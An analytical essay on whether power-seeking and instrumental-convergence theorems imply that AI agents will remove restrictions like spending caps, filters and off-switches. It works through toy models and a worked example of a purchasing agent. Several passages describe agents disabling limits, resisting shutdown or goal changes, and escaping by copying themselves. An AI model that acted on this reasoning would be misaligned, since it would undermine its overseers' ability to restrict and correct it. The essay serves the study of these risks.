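# Do Power-Seeking Theorems Imply That Agents Will Remove Their Restrictions?

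## The question and the concepts it needs

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that act to achieve goals. In the theorems' models, an agent moves from one situation to the next and collects reward on the way. The theorems show that for most goals, in a sense they define exactly, the best course keeps options open and avoids shutdown. This matters to AI safety because people who deploy AI agents limit them with permissions, budgets, action filters and off-switches. If escaping these limits were the best course for most goals, the limits would be a weaker safeguard than they look.

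Suppose a software agent buys parts for a robotics workshop, and the owner has capped its spending at $1,000 a day. The cap is a number on a settings page that the agent's login can edit, so on any day the agent could raise the cap instead of ordering parts. With a higher cap, it could still buy everything it can buy now, and much more.

One argument that the agent will raise the cap is that most goals favour keeping options open, and raising the cap opens options, so most agents will favour raising it. A proof supports the first premise, but that premise is not about agents or caps. The argument also needs two further steps, either of which could fail: showing that raising a cap counts as keeping options open in the sense used in the proof, and showing that agents will do what most goals favour.

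### The spending cap as a decision problem

Most of the theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models made of states, actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The workshop can be modelled with three states. In Capped, the cap is in force and basic parts arrive. In Settings, the agent spends the day on the settings page and nothing arrives. In Uncapped, the cap is gone and better parts arrive. From Capped or Uncapped, the agent can order as usual and stay in the same state, or go to Settings. From Settings, it can go to either Capped or Uncapped. Every action here has one certain result, but an MDP could also include a one-in-ten chance that the settings page fails to save.

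The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Suppose Capped is worth 1 a day, Settings 0 and Uncapped 3. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The two policies that matter here are ordering as usual forever, and lifting the cap and then staying in Uncapped.

Comparing them requires a discount rate, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that comes t days from now is multiplied by γ^t, so the smaller γ is, the more the agent favours immediate rewards over future ones (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). With γ at 0.9, ordering as usual earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Lifting the cap earns 1 today, nothing tomorrow and 3 a day from then on, for a total of 1 + 3 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 25.3. With γ at 0.2, the totals are 1.25 and 1.15, so lifting the cap is no longer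 worth the lost day. The break-even point is γ = 1/3, because lifting the cap earns more exactly when 3γ² + 3γ³ + … exceeds γ + γ² + …, or when 3γ is greater than 1.

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that there can be more than one optimal policy, and that an optimal policy depends only on the current state. So if the owner once asked the agent to leave the settings page alone, that request can affect an optimal policy only if the states record it.

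The optimal action can change when only the goal changes. If the goal requires only basic parts, so that Capped and Uncapped are both worth 1, lifting the cap just wastes a day (9.1 against 10, at γ = 0.9). If the 1 and the 3 are swapped, ordering as usual is much better. The theorems are therefore about how many goals "favour" each action, meaning that the action is optimal for them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals favour the action that keeps more options open. "Most" refers to a count over reshuffled reward functions, not the probability that anyone will build an agent with such a goal. The three-state workshop is too crude for that count, because a realistic uncapped agent could also keep buying basic parts, and how this option is modelled has large effects.

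An end state is a state in which the agent can remain forever. Capped and Uncapped are both end states. A fourth state, Off, for an agent that the owner has shut down, would also be an end state, but unlike the other two, it would have no action leading out of it.

### Useful for most goals, or pursued by most agents

The idea behind the theorems predates them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracted them. These "drives" included protecting themselves, acquiring resources, and protecting their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2008.

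The standard formulation is the instrumental convergence thesis of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, several instrumental values (things worth having for the sake of something else) are convergent, meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different final goals and in many different situations. Bostrom presents this as "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The spending cap falls most naturally under resource acquisition.

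None of this requires an agent to want money or freedom for their own sake. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for that reason, and points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, although filing them serves many human goals. An agent that lifted its cap would do so because that option came out ahead in its calculation, as it did for the workshop at γ = 0.9.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims that Bostrom's sentence joins with the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow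 even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have more than one goal and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one of them.

Even for an agent without scruples, there is a second gap, because an action can help achieve a goal without being the best way to achieve it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket, which would help a traveller get to San Francisco but is a bad purchase if someone else sells one for $400. To call a strategy convergent, one has to believe that nothing outside it would serve most goals better. That is much easier to believe of a broad strategy ("acquire resources") than of a narrow one ("acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes"). Lifting the cap through the settings page is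 a fairly narrow strategy, and the agent might do better to ask the owner for a bigger budget or find a cheaper supplier. Bostrom similarly concedes that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values, but not the specific actions by which it will do so.

A theorem about optimal policies establishes more than Goal Realization but less than Goal Pursuit, Thorstad's two claims. An optimal action is at least as good as every alternative in the model, costs included, so the $20,000 ticket does not qualify. In the bank robbery example, an MDP's reward function is supposed to contain everything the agent cares about, so an agent with scruples has a reward function that makes robbery a poor choice, and the count of goals should include that function. The theorem does not establish Goal Pursuit because it leaves open which reward functions real agents will have, and whether real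 agents follow optimal policies for any reward function at all. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formalization of highly intelligent agents and leave the step to learned, real-world policies to future work.

Thorstad's main target is a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue such values to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent can remove a spending cap without any prospect of disempowering humanity, so evidence too weak to support the catastrophic claim might still support the claim about caps.

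### Five kinds of restriction

A restriction is a limit that someone else has placed on what an agent can do, know or bring about, and that the agent might be able to remove. The speed of light also limits the agent, but it isn't a restriction in this sense because no action can remove it. Spending caps, filters and off-switches are all restrictions, but they are represented in different parts of the mathematical model, so a result about one may not apply to another.

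The cap on the settings page is a changeable feature of the environment, like a locked door or a file permission. The agent's actions are carried out as chosen, but the environment limits their results. Removing the restriction means reaching a state where the agent's actions can have results they couldn't have before. Physical restraint, which Turner and colleagues use to illustrate having little power, is another restriction of this kind. This is the kind of restriction that an ordinary MDP represents most easily.

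An override can change what happens after the agent chooses an action. Suppose that the workshop's payment software cancels any order above $1,000. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) models this formally for reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns from reward. Its modified-action MDP adds to a standard MDP the probability that each action actually takes place, given the state and the agent's policy. Because that probability can depend on the policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tries to interpret the hidden activations of a neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. What the agent chooses can therefore differ from what it does, and "the optimal policy" could refer to either.

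An off-switch is different again, because it may take nothing away from the agent today but could be used to shut it down later. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The owner might also threaten to modify the agent, say by giving the purchasing agent a new goal next month. Bostrom argues that an agent has a similar reason to resist this, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. An MDP can represent shutdown with the state Off, but it has no obvious way to represent a change of reward function halfway through.

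Limits on information are a fourth kind of restriction. The owner might hide some suppliers' prices from the agent, or hide the level of the cap. The agent in an MDP always observes which state it is in, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this property to define MDPs within a broader class of models. A theorem about MDPs therefore cannot directly describe an agent that would gain by finding out what state it is in. A separate argument applies to limits on information. Bostrom notes that formal models measure the value of information as how much better an agent can expect to do by making its best decisions with the information than without it. This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero when the information would never change a decision. The argument assumes that the agent does not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake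 and that other agents cannot read its mind.

Finally, the owner might leave the settings page open and change the agent's goal instead, either by subtracting reward for every dollar spent above $1,000 or by training the agent until it is averse to overspending. Both methods limit spending through the goal rather than through an external restriction. A fine taken from the agent's account would be external, because it is part of the environment, and the agent might find a way to avoid paying it. But when the penalty is in the reward function, spending $5,000 is a bad outcome by the agent's own goal, and deleting the penalty would make that outcome more likely. Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity is that an agent has a reason to resist having its goal replaced. Here that helps the owner, because it gives the agent a reason to keep its aversion to overspending.

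How far this protects the owner depends on what the penalty applies to. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, Omohundro (2009) imagined giving a system a "revulsion" to changing its own source code. He predicted that it would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building proxy agents to run the altered code. He also claimed that systems will want to preserve their utility functions. The two claims are consistent because a system can keep its aversion to an act and still look for another route to the result, if the rest of its goal rewards that result. A penalty for spending above $1,000 by any route is much less vulnerable to this kind of workaround than a penalty for opening the settings page.

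Any argument that counts goals also works poorly for internal limits. The counting involves reshuffling rewards among the states, which moves the penalty too. Most goals in the resulting majority therefore lack the penalty where the owner put it. In Arbital's analogy, someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, however many other utility functions would make that the best choice.

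### Two tests for a theorem

Anyone who cites a theorem in support of the quick argument about the cap needs to show that its conclusion covers restrictions and that its assumptions hold once a restriction is in place. A proof that most goals favour staying out of Off applies directly to the off-switch, but an agent under a spending cap is still running. Payment software that cancels orders violates the assumption that the agent's chosen actions are carried out, and hidden prices violate the assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. A theorem may meet one of these requirements without meeting the other, and the answer may depend on the kind of restriction.

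## When removing a restriction only adds options

Raising the workshop's spending cap leaves the agent able to place every order it could place before. The argument for restrictions like this is very short and doesn't require an MDP, symmetry or counting goals.

Let R be the set of outcomes the agent can reach under the restriction and U the set it can reach without it, and suppose that everything in R is also in U. For any goal, represented by a utility function that gives each outcome a number, the best outcome in U is at least as good as the best outcome in R, because the best outcome in R is also in U. So no agent does worse by removing the restriction, whatever its goal. If actions have uncertain results, the same argument applies to expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

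"No worse" is a weak conclusion, though. The agent does strictly better only if something in U beats everything in R, so the restriction must have ruled out every best outcome. An agent that wants only basic parts costing less than $1,000 a day gains nothing from a higher cap, and we can't infer from the argument what an indifferent agent will do.

Economists studied this pattern long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if they rank every set at least as high as each of its subsets. Kreps also let them value two sets combined strictly more than either set alone, and proved that they then choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Someone sure of their tastes would value the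 combined set no more than the better of the two, since that one already contains the item they would pick.

The agents in the power-seeking theorems know their own goals, and only the outside observer is uncertain about those goals. Such an agent has no use for options in general. If it removes a restriction, it does so to get a particular outcome or follow a particular plan that the restriction ruled out.

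### Inclusion and interiority

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) turns the short argument into a general theory. The earlier theorems mostly assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time, or that it acts in a particular kind of environment. Tarsney uses decision trees instead. At some points the agent picks a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three), which the agent can value in any way.

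A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, which determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls that list of probabilities a lottery. If the agent orders from a supplier that delivers nine times in ten, its lottery is 0.9 on "parts arrive" and 0.1 on "no parts". Each tree offers a set of lotteries, and because a strategy can include coin flips, the agent can also get any mixture of two lotteries in the set. An agent deciding whether to lift its cap is choosing between two smaller trees, and only the best lottery in each matters to it.

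One set of lotteries includes another when it contains every lottery in the other, and the inclusion is strict when it also contains at least one more. Interiority is more demanding. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent getting one outcome for certain, and a set of lotteries is a region of that triangle. Interiority holds when the smaller region lies inside the larger one without touching its edge, so that the larger region extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.

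Tarsney predicts the choices of an agent with unknown goals by treating its utility function as a random draw. The draw must be symmetric, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must also be regular, which means it gives some probability to every region of possible goals. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero. The agent chooses at random between tied options.

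Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that under strict inclusion, such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one, but not certain to. If the agent's best lottery is in both sets, the options tie and the agent chooses either with equal probability. Only goals whose best lottery is missing from the smaller set favor the larger one, so the proof has to show that such goals have a probability above zero. The smaller set contains all mixtures of its members, which makes it convex, so a straight line (or a hyperplane, with more outcomes) can separate it from any missing lottery. That line corresponds to a utility function that ranks the missing lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking, so there is a region of such goals, and regularity ensures that this region has a probability above zero.

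Removal is "more likely" here largely because indifferent agents decide by coin flip. Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, the agent can bring about any permitted one for certain, and the restriction forbids just one. If no two outcomes tie in value, the forbidden one is best for 1% of goals. Agents with those goals remove the restriction. The other 99% are indifferent, so half of them remove it too, for a total of 50.5%. If indifferent agents left the settings page alone instead, the total would be 1%.

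Proposition 2 does not have this weakness. Under interiority, the random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. The larger set contains every lottery close enough to the agent's best lottery in the smaller set, so the agent can get a strictly better one by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The only exception is an agent that values every outcome equally, which the random draw excludes.

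Suppose the three possible outcomes are that the workshop finishes a drone, a robot arm or a printer first. Under the cap, the purchasing agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. Without the cap, it can reach 80%, leaving 10% for each. If the agent's favourite outcome has utility 1, its least favourite 0 and the remaining one m, lifting the cap raises its expected utility from 0.5 + 0.25m to 0.8 + 0.1m, a gain of between 0.15 and 0.3 for every possible goal.

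Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in this way, but concedes that this takes quite a bit of idealization. Interiority fails if the restricted agent can rule out any outcome for certain. If the capped agent can make sure that the arm never comes first by never ordering a motor, an agent that cares only about preventing that outcome already has everything it wants. Most real limits leave an agent able to prevent some outcome, so inclusion is usually the most one can hope for.

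Tarsney also applies the two relations to survival, and so in effect to the off-switch. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, over what happens in its absence. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, then staying on preserves that option and typically adds others. But doing nothing might not produce the same lottery. An owner who has switched off the purchasing agent might hire a human buyer the next morning, whereas an owner with an idle agent might wait weeks for parts.

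### Hidden information as a special case

Inclusion also covers limits on information, which theorems about MDPs can't describe directly. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses, which is the rule behind Bostrom's point about information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a logician.

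Suppose the owner hides supplier B's prices from the agent. Supplier A always provides 5 parts for the day's budget. Supplier B provides 8 if its prices are low and 1 if they are high, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Without seeing B's prices, the agent expects 5 parts from A and 4.5 from B, so it orders from A. If it could see them, it could order from B when they are low and from A when they are high, for an average of 6.5 parts.

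The uninformed agent has two strategies, "always A" and "always B". The informed agent keeps both and gains two more that depend on what the list contains. Tarsney uses this to derive the claim that agents have reason to acquire information. Good's own proof compares two probability-weighted sums, one for an agent that looks first and picks the best action for each possible finding, and one for an agent that doesn't look and picks one action for all the findings. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. Giving each US state the tax regime that maximizes its residents' income can't produce less total income than the best single regime for the whole country.

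If supplier B could provide at most 4 parts, the price list would never change the agent's order, and the agent would have no reason to get around the restriction.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions: the observation is free, it changes nothing relevant, and the agent knows that it will respond sensibly to what it learns. The second assumption fails in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed and lights it to make sure that it is dry. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a supplier's account to read a hidden price list may find that the supplier no longer sells to it.

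Knowledge can also hurt an agent when someone else has predicted how the agent will use it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces an infallible predictor. The predictor has already awarded it 100 paperclips if and only if it predicted that the agent would later hand over one. The agent will learn the prediction unless it first gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. Once it knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand over the paperclip, so the predictor will have awarded it nothing. If it stays ignorant and treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip and end up with 9 (100 − 90 − 1), so it gives up the 90. A more resolute agent, able to stick to a plan, would keep the 90, hand over the one paperclip even after learning the prediction, and end up with 99.

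This doesn't contradict Tarsney's propositions, which assume that the chances in a decision tree don't depend on anyone's predictions of what the agent will do. But it shows how much that assumption matters. A more ordinary example is an owner who guesses how the agent would use permissions before granting them.

### How many goals, and how much they gain

Proposition 1 doesn't show how much more likely removal is than leaving the restriction alone. Tarsney leaves that calculation to future work, but notes that one could do it by assuming that each outcome's value is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

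Suppose there are nine outcomes and the restriction permits three of them. Each goal gives every outcome a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the restriction forbids the best one for 6/9 of goals, or about 67%. An agent with one of these goals does strictly better without the restriction, and for the other third of goals removal makes no difference. The best of n values averages n/(n + 1), so the agent averages 3/4 = 0.75 under the restriction and 9/10 = 0.90 without it. The average gain from removal is 0.15 over all goals, or 0.225 over the goals for which removal helps.

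All this assumes that removing the restriction doesn't itself lower the agent's utility. If removal lowers utility by 0.1, the best forbidden outcome has to beat the best permitted one by more than 0.1, which happens for only 47% of goals. With the other 53%, including all those that were neutral before, the agent does better by leaving the restriction in place. Removal stops being better for most goals when the reduction reaches about 0.08. The table compares this restriction with a looser one that forbids only one of nine outcomes.

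| Cost of removal | Goals that favour removal, 3 of 9 outcomes permitted | Goals that favour removal, 8 of 9 outcomes permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 20% | under 1% |

If removing the tighter restriction carries a penalty of 0.1, doing so gives a slightly worse result for most goals. It still raises the average result by 0.05, because a minority of goals have much larger gains.

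The example also assumes that removal is certain to succeed. If a failed attempt just leaves the restriction in place, trying is still never worse than not trying, but if failure carries a penalty, trying can be worse. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with an outcome worth 0, the lowest possible value. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the best forbidden outcome, multiplied by the probability of success, is worth more than each of the three permitted outcomes. The share of goals for which this holds is two-thirds of the cube of the probability of success, which is 49% with a 10% chance of failure and 8% with a 50% chance.

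The least obvious assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether the restriction stands. The proof treats ordering basic parts under the cap and placing the same order without the cap as one outcome. If the agent places any value on having stayed within its owner's limit, these are two different outcomes, and inclusion fails. Gallow argues for modelling real decisions in this finer way, so that each outcome can result from only one of the available acts, because a real agent might care how it got what it wanted.

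In the nine-outcome example, this would mean three outcomes with the restriction in place and nine different ones after removal. If all twelve values are independent, the best outcome comes after removal for 9/12 of goals, or 75%. That is more than before, but the other 25% now strictly favour keeping the restriction, which no goal did when removal carried no penalty and the outcomes were the same. Because the options after removal now contain only a relabelled copy of the permitted ones (permuted inclusion), removal is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good for every goal, and we can only say what share of goals favour it.

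Full independence is an odd assumption, though, since an agent that likes basic parts under a cap will presumably like them without one. A more natural model keeps the nine values and adds a small liking or dislike for the act of removal. A dislike of 0.1 has the same effect as a cost of 0.1, so 47% of goals favour removal. But a liking of any size breaks all the ties in favour of removal, so every goal favours it. If half of agents have a dislike of 0.1 and the other half an equal liking, 73% favour removal. This fits Tarsney's view that such preferences rule out any guarantee but need not overturn the tendency, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. An owner who has trained an agent to respect its spending cap does have such a reason, so the even split is the wrong model for that agent.

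### Is the result a tautology?

Gallow objects that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then it is useful, but in the same sense so are birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena, if they come without drawbacks. That gives us no reason to expect advanced AI systems to stock up on candles. Gallow adds that if power means having more options, its usefulness is uncertain, because more options take longer to consider and can make others resentful.

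Tarsney replies that the definition Gallow has in mind depends on the agent's particular ends, whereas inclusion and interiority don't. Tarsney considers the propositions elementary but not empty. They unite survival, information and resources, which others had listed as separate goals. They also have consequences for choices in which gaining power has a downside. An agent that strictly prefers the larger set will sacrifice something, or accept some risk of a bad outcome, to get it. Under interiority, every agent with a goal will do so if the sacrifice or risk is small enough. Under inclusion, some agents will, and none will sacrifice anything to move to the smaller set.

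Good's theorem, "look before you leap, if looking is free", is a useful precedent because Ahmed and Salow argue that it may be false, although it also sounds too obvious to need a proof. Their example is a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, where a glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. If it is at 52, two of the three are odd. The evidence therefore always favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?", and someone who can bet on the answer does better not to look. Whether the example works depends on disputed claims about perception. If it does, Good's proof has a false premise, so the theorem isn't a tautology.

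Tarsney's reply answers the charge of emptiness, but the candles remain a fair comparison. Inclusion holds for free candles just as it does for a free increase in the spending cap. The two differ in how many goals have their best outcome among the added options, and in how much better that outcome is. Inclusion determines neither. Both restrictions in the table satisfy it, yet the number of goals for which removal is worth giving up 0.1 differs about tenfold between them.

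Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion, because most actions close off some options while opening others. Restrictions may be a partial exception. A filter that blocks certain orders, or a permission that the owner has withheld, is designed only to take options away, so removing the restriction can add options and do little else. The trade-offs are more likely to come from the process of removing it. The workshop's agent has to spend a day on the settings page, and no parts arrive that day.

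## Applying the theorem to restrictions short of shutdown

Shutdown is the easiest case for Turner and colleagues' theorem that most goals favour keeping options open, because it leaves the agent with only one end state, while almost any alternative leaves it with more. An agent under a spending cap, however, is still running and has outcomes to choose from. A model small enough to work out by hand shows what the theorem implies for such a restriction.

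### Three outcomes under the restriction, nine without it

The agent first chooses whether to comply with the restriction or disable it. It can then pick one of three end states if it complied, or one of nine different end states if it didn't. It can't stop before reaching an end state. A goal gives each end state a reward, an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes its average reward per day over an unlimited future, so the days spent reaching an end state don't affect its choice.

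If the choice is permanent, the agent takes the branch that contains its favourite of the twelve end states. As in the earlier example with twelve separate outcomes, it prefers to disable the restriction under 9/12 of goals and strictly prefers to keep it under 3/12.

Since this is permuted inclusion, the argument for disabling has to use relabelled goals. We pair each restricted end state with a different one of the nine and swap the rewards within each pair. If a goal favours complying, its highest reward is on one of the three restricted end states. The swap moves that reward to one of the nine, so the new goal favours disabling. No two goals become the same goal after the swap, so at least as many goals favour disabling as favour complying. Theorem 6.13, Turner and colleagues' result about where agents that maximize average reward end up, uses swaps like this one.

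The size of the majority depends on the goal whose rewards are rearranged. If one end state is worth 1 and the rest 0, there are twelve possible arrangements, and nine of them favour disabling. If two end states are worth 1, there are 66 arrangements, of which 36 favour disabling, 3 favour complying and 27 favour neither. If eleven are worth 1, no arrangement favours either branch, because both always contain an end state worth 1. The theorem guarantees only that the arrangements favouring complying never outnumber those favouring disabling.

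Inclusion needed no assumption about which goals are likely, because it covered each agent separately. Here the swapped goal belongs to a different agent, so we can't conclude anything from the argument about the agent we started with. To turn the count into a probability, we have to assume that a goal and its swapped version are equally likely. Training can make this assumption false without changing the agent's options. If it adds 0.1 to the reward of every outcome under the restriction, the share of goals that favour disabling the restriction falls from 75% to 53%, and with a bonus of 0.2 it falls to 36%.

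Tarsney proves a similar result for decision trees, using the same kind of random agent as before. According to Proposition 3, if one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another, the random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. It need not be more likely, even when the larger set contains additional lotteries. Tarsney's counterexample can be adapted to the workshop. Complying gives a 1/2 chance that the drone is finished first, 1/3 for the robot arm and 1/6 for the printer. Disabling the cap lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the drone and the arm turns the complying lottery into the first of these, so disabling offers a copy of it and one extra lottery. But the printer's chance is 1/6 in every lottery, so agents that prefer the drone to the arm comply and agents that prefer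 the arm disable the cap. The extra lottery only benefits agents that would have disabled the cap anyway, so the split is still even.

Proposition 4 uses a stronger condition, permuted interiority, which requires the relabelled copy to lie inside the larger set without touching its edge. The random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one, though not certain to. Suppose complying gives the drone an 80% chance and the others 10% each. Without the cap, the agent can raise either the arm or the printer to 90%, with 5% for each of the others, but can't get the drone above 50%, with 25% for each of the others. If the three outcomes have independent uniform values, the agent does better by disabling the cap under 69% of goals. An agent that cares only about the drone will still keep the cap.

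### Disabling now or later

So far the agent has had one chance to choose, but most agents under a restriction can comply today and reconsider tomorrow. Suppose complying only postpones the decision by a day, after which the agent must either settle into one of the three restricted end states or disable the restriction and go on to one of the nine. Disabling is still irreversible.

Turner and colleagues measure how much an agent can still achieve from a state by the state's POWER, which is the average, over goals, of the best reward the agent can obtain from there. For a fully patient agent that can reach n end states, POWER here is the average of the highest of n random draws, which is n/(n + 1).

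| The agent's position | End states within reach | POWER | Goals whose favourite is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying for now | 12 | 12/13 (0.92) | 100% |
| Restriction disabled for good | 9 | 9/10 (0.90) | 75% |
| Restricted for good | 3 | 3/4 (0.75) | 25% |

So complying for now keeps the most options open. If the agent disables the restriction on the first day, it gives up three outcomes, and every outcome it gains would still be available on the second day.

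This is a problem for the argument that agents will disable their restrictions because they want to keep their options open. Most agents will still disable the restriction at some point, because the favourite end state for three-quarters of goals is one of the nine. Turner and colleagues warn that Theorem 6.13 needs to be applied carefully because it describes where agents end up, not when they act. They require a fork whose two branches lead to entirely separate sets of end states before drawing a conclusion about the agent's next action. The permanent choice met this condition. Once the agent can postpone the choice, the nine outcomes are available on both branches, so the theorem no longer determines which action comes first.

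The 0.02 advantage of complying comes entirely from the quarter of goals that rank a restricted outcome highest. Under the other three-quarters, the agent gains nothing by waiting. If it discounts the future even slightly, it loses a little by waiting, provided that the day of waiting is worth less to it than the outcome at the end. Disabling at once is then better under most goals, even though complying has more POWER.

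An appendix to the paper gives an example with the same structure. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three lasting outcomes, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second. Yet the first action is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a longer route to the best outcome. POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a few can outweigh a small loss for many, but the share of goals for which an action is optimal does not depend on the size of the gains.

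The extra options do have value for an agent that won't learn until tomorrow which outcome is best. Kreps's people had a similar reason to keep a larger set, because they were unsure of their future tastes. Before the agent finds out, it expects 12/13 from waiting and 9/10 from disabling now, so it waits if the delay loses it little value.

This analysis assumes that the agent can still disable the restriction tomorrow. If the owner might make the restriction permanent overnight, waiting could leave the agent with three outcomes instead of twelve. Once the chance of this exceeds 2/15, or about 13%, disabling the restriction now gives more POWER on average. But for the three-quarters of goals whose favourite outcome lies beyond the restriction, any chance of a lockout makes disabling it now strictly better, even for a fully patient agent. So if an owner announces that the settings page will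 be locked next week, agents with those goals have a reason to disable the restriction before then.

### Restrictions with a switch

In the workshop the agent can also put the cap back. Proposition 5.5 in the paper covers a simple case of such reversible changes. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards.

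This is because an agent with the restriction on can flip the switch and then follow, one day behind, the best plan of an agent with it off. It loses at most about a day's reward, and POWER, which averages rewards over time, gives a single day a weight of at most 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99. In the permanent version of the model, the gap between the disabled and restricted positions was 0.15. Lifting the workshop's cap takes two steps, through the settings page, so the bound applies twice and comes to 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

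A patient agent, then, gains hardly any power by lifting a cap that it can lift or restore at will, because it already has that power through its ability to edit the page. It may still lift the cap to get better parts, but only if its goal requires them.

Critics have objected that the paper's theorems often don't apply where the agent can reverse its actions or go round in cycles, and the conditions in the paper support this objection. Proposition 6.9, which holds at every discount rate, can show that one action leads to more POWER than another only if the agent can't return to the point of choice after taking the action that leaves it fewer options. An agent that complies today and faces the same choice tomorrow violates that condition. The result about forks doesn't apply either, because an agent that can always go back can reach the same end states whichever way it goes first. Turner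 and colleagues describe the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9 as hard to satisfy, but they expect suitable forks to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

Shutdown meets the requirement because no action leads out of Off. Permissions, budgets and filters usually don't, because people design them to be adjustable. The irreversible model fits better when an agent could copy itself to a server its owner can't reach, or delete the only account that can restrict it.

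It also matters who controls the setting. If the owner notices the higher cap, resets it and takes away the agent's access to the settings page, the agent can't raise it again.

### What the agent gives up

An owner who discovers that the agent has disabled a restriction will probably respond, and in the model that response can remove outcomes that disabling would otherwise have made available. If the owner withdraws enough access to eliminate six of the nine outcomes on the disabling branch, three remain on each branch and the goals split evenly. If only two remain on the disabling branch, 60% of goals favour complying.

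Compliance can also give an agent new options. Suppose an owner who has seen the agent respect its cap for a year puts it in charge of a second workshop, which adds six outcomes that only a trusted agent can reach. Each side then has nine outcomes, so the split is even again. If the owner instead rewards good conduct by raising the cap, the trusted agent ends up with both its original outcomes and the ones it would have gained by disabling the cap. Patient agents then have no reason to disable anything, whatever their goals. Thorstad's point that gaining power can hinder an agent's other goals applies here even to an agent that doesn't care about trust for its own sake, because it needs trust to get what it does care about.

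Some restrictions are useful because of how they affect others. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so a promise not to go above $16,000 isn't credible. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

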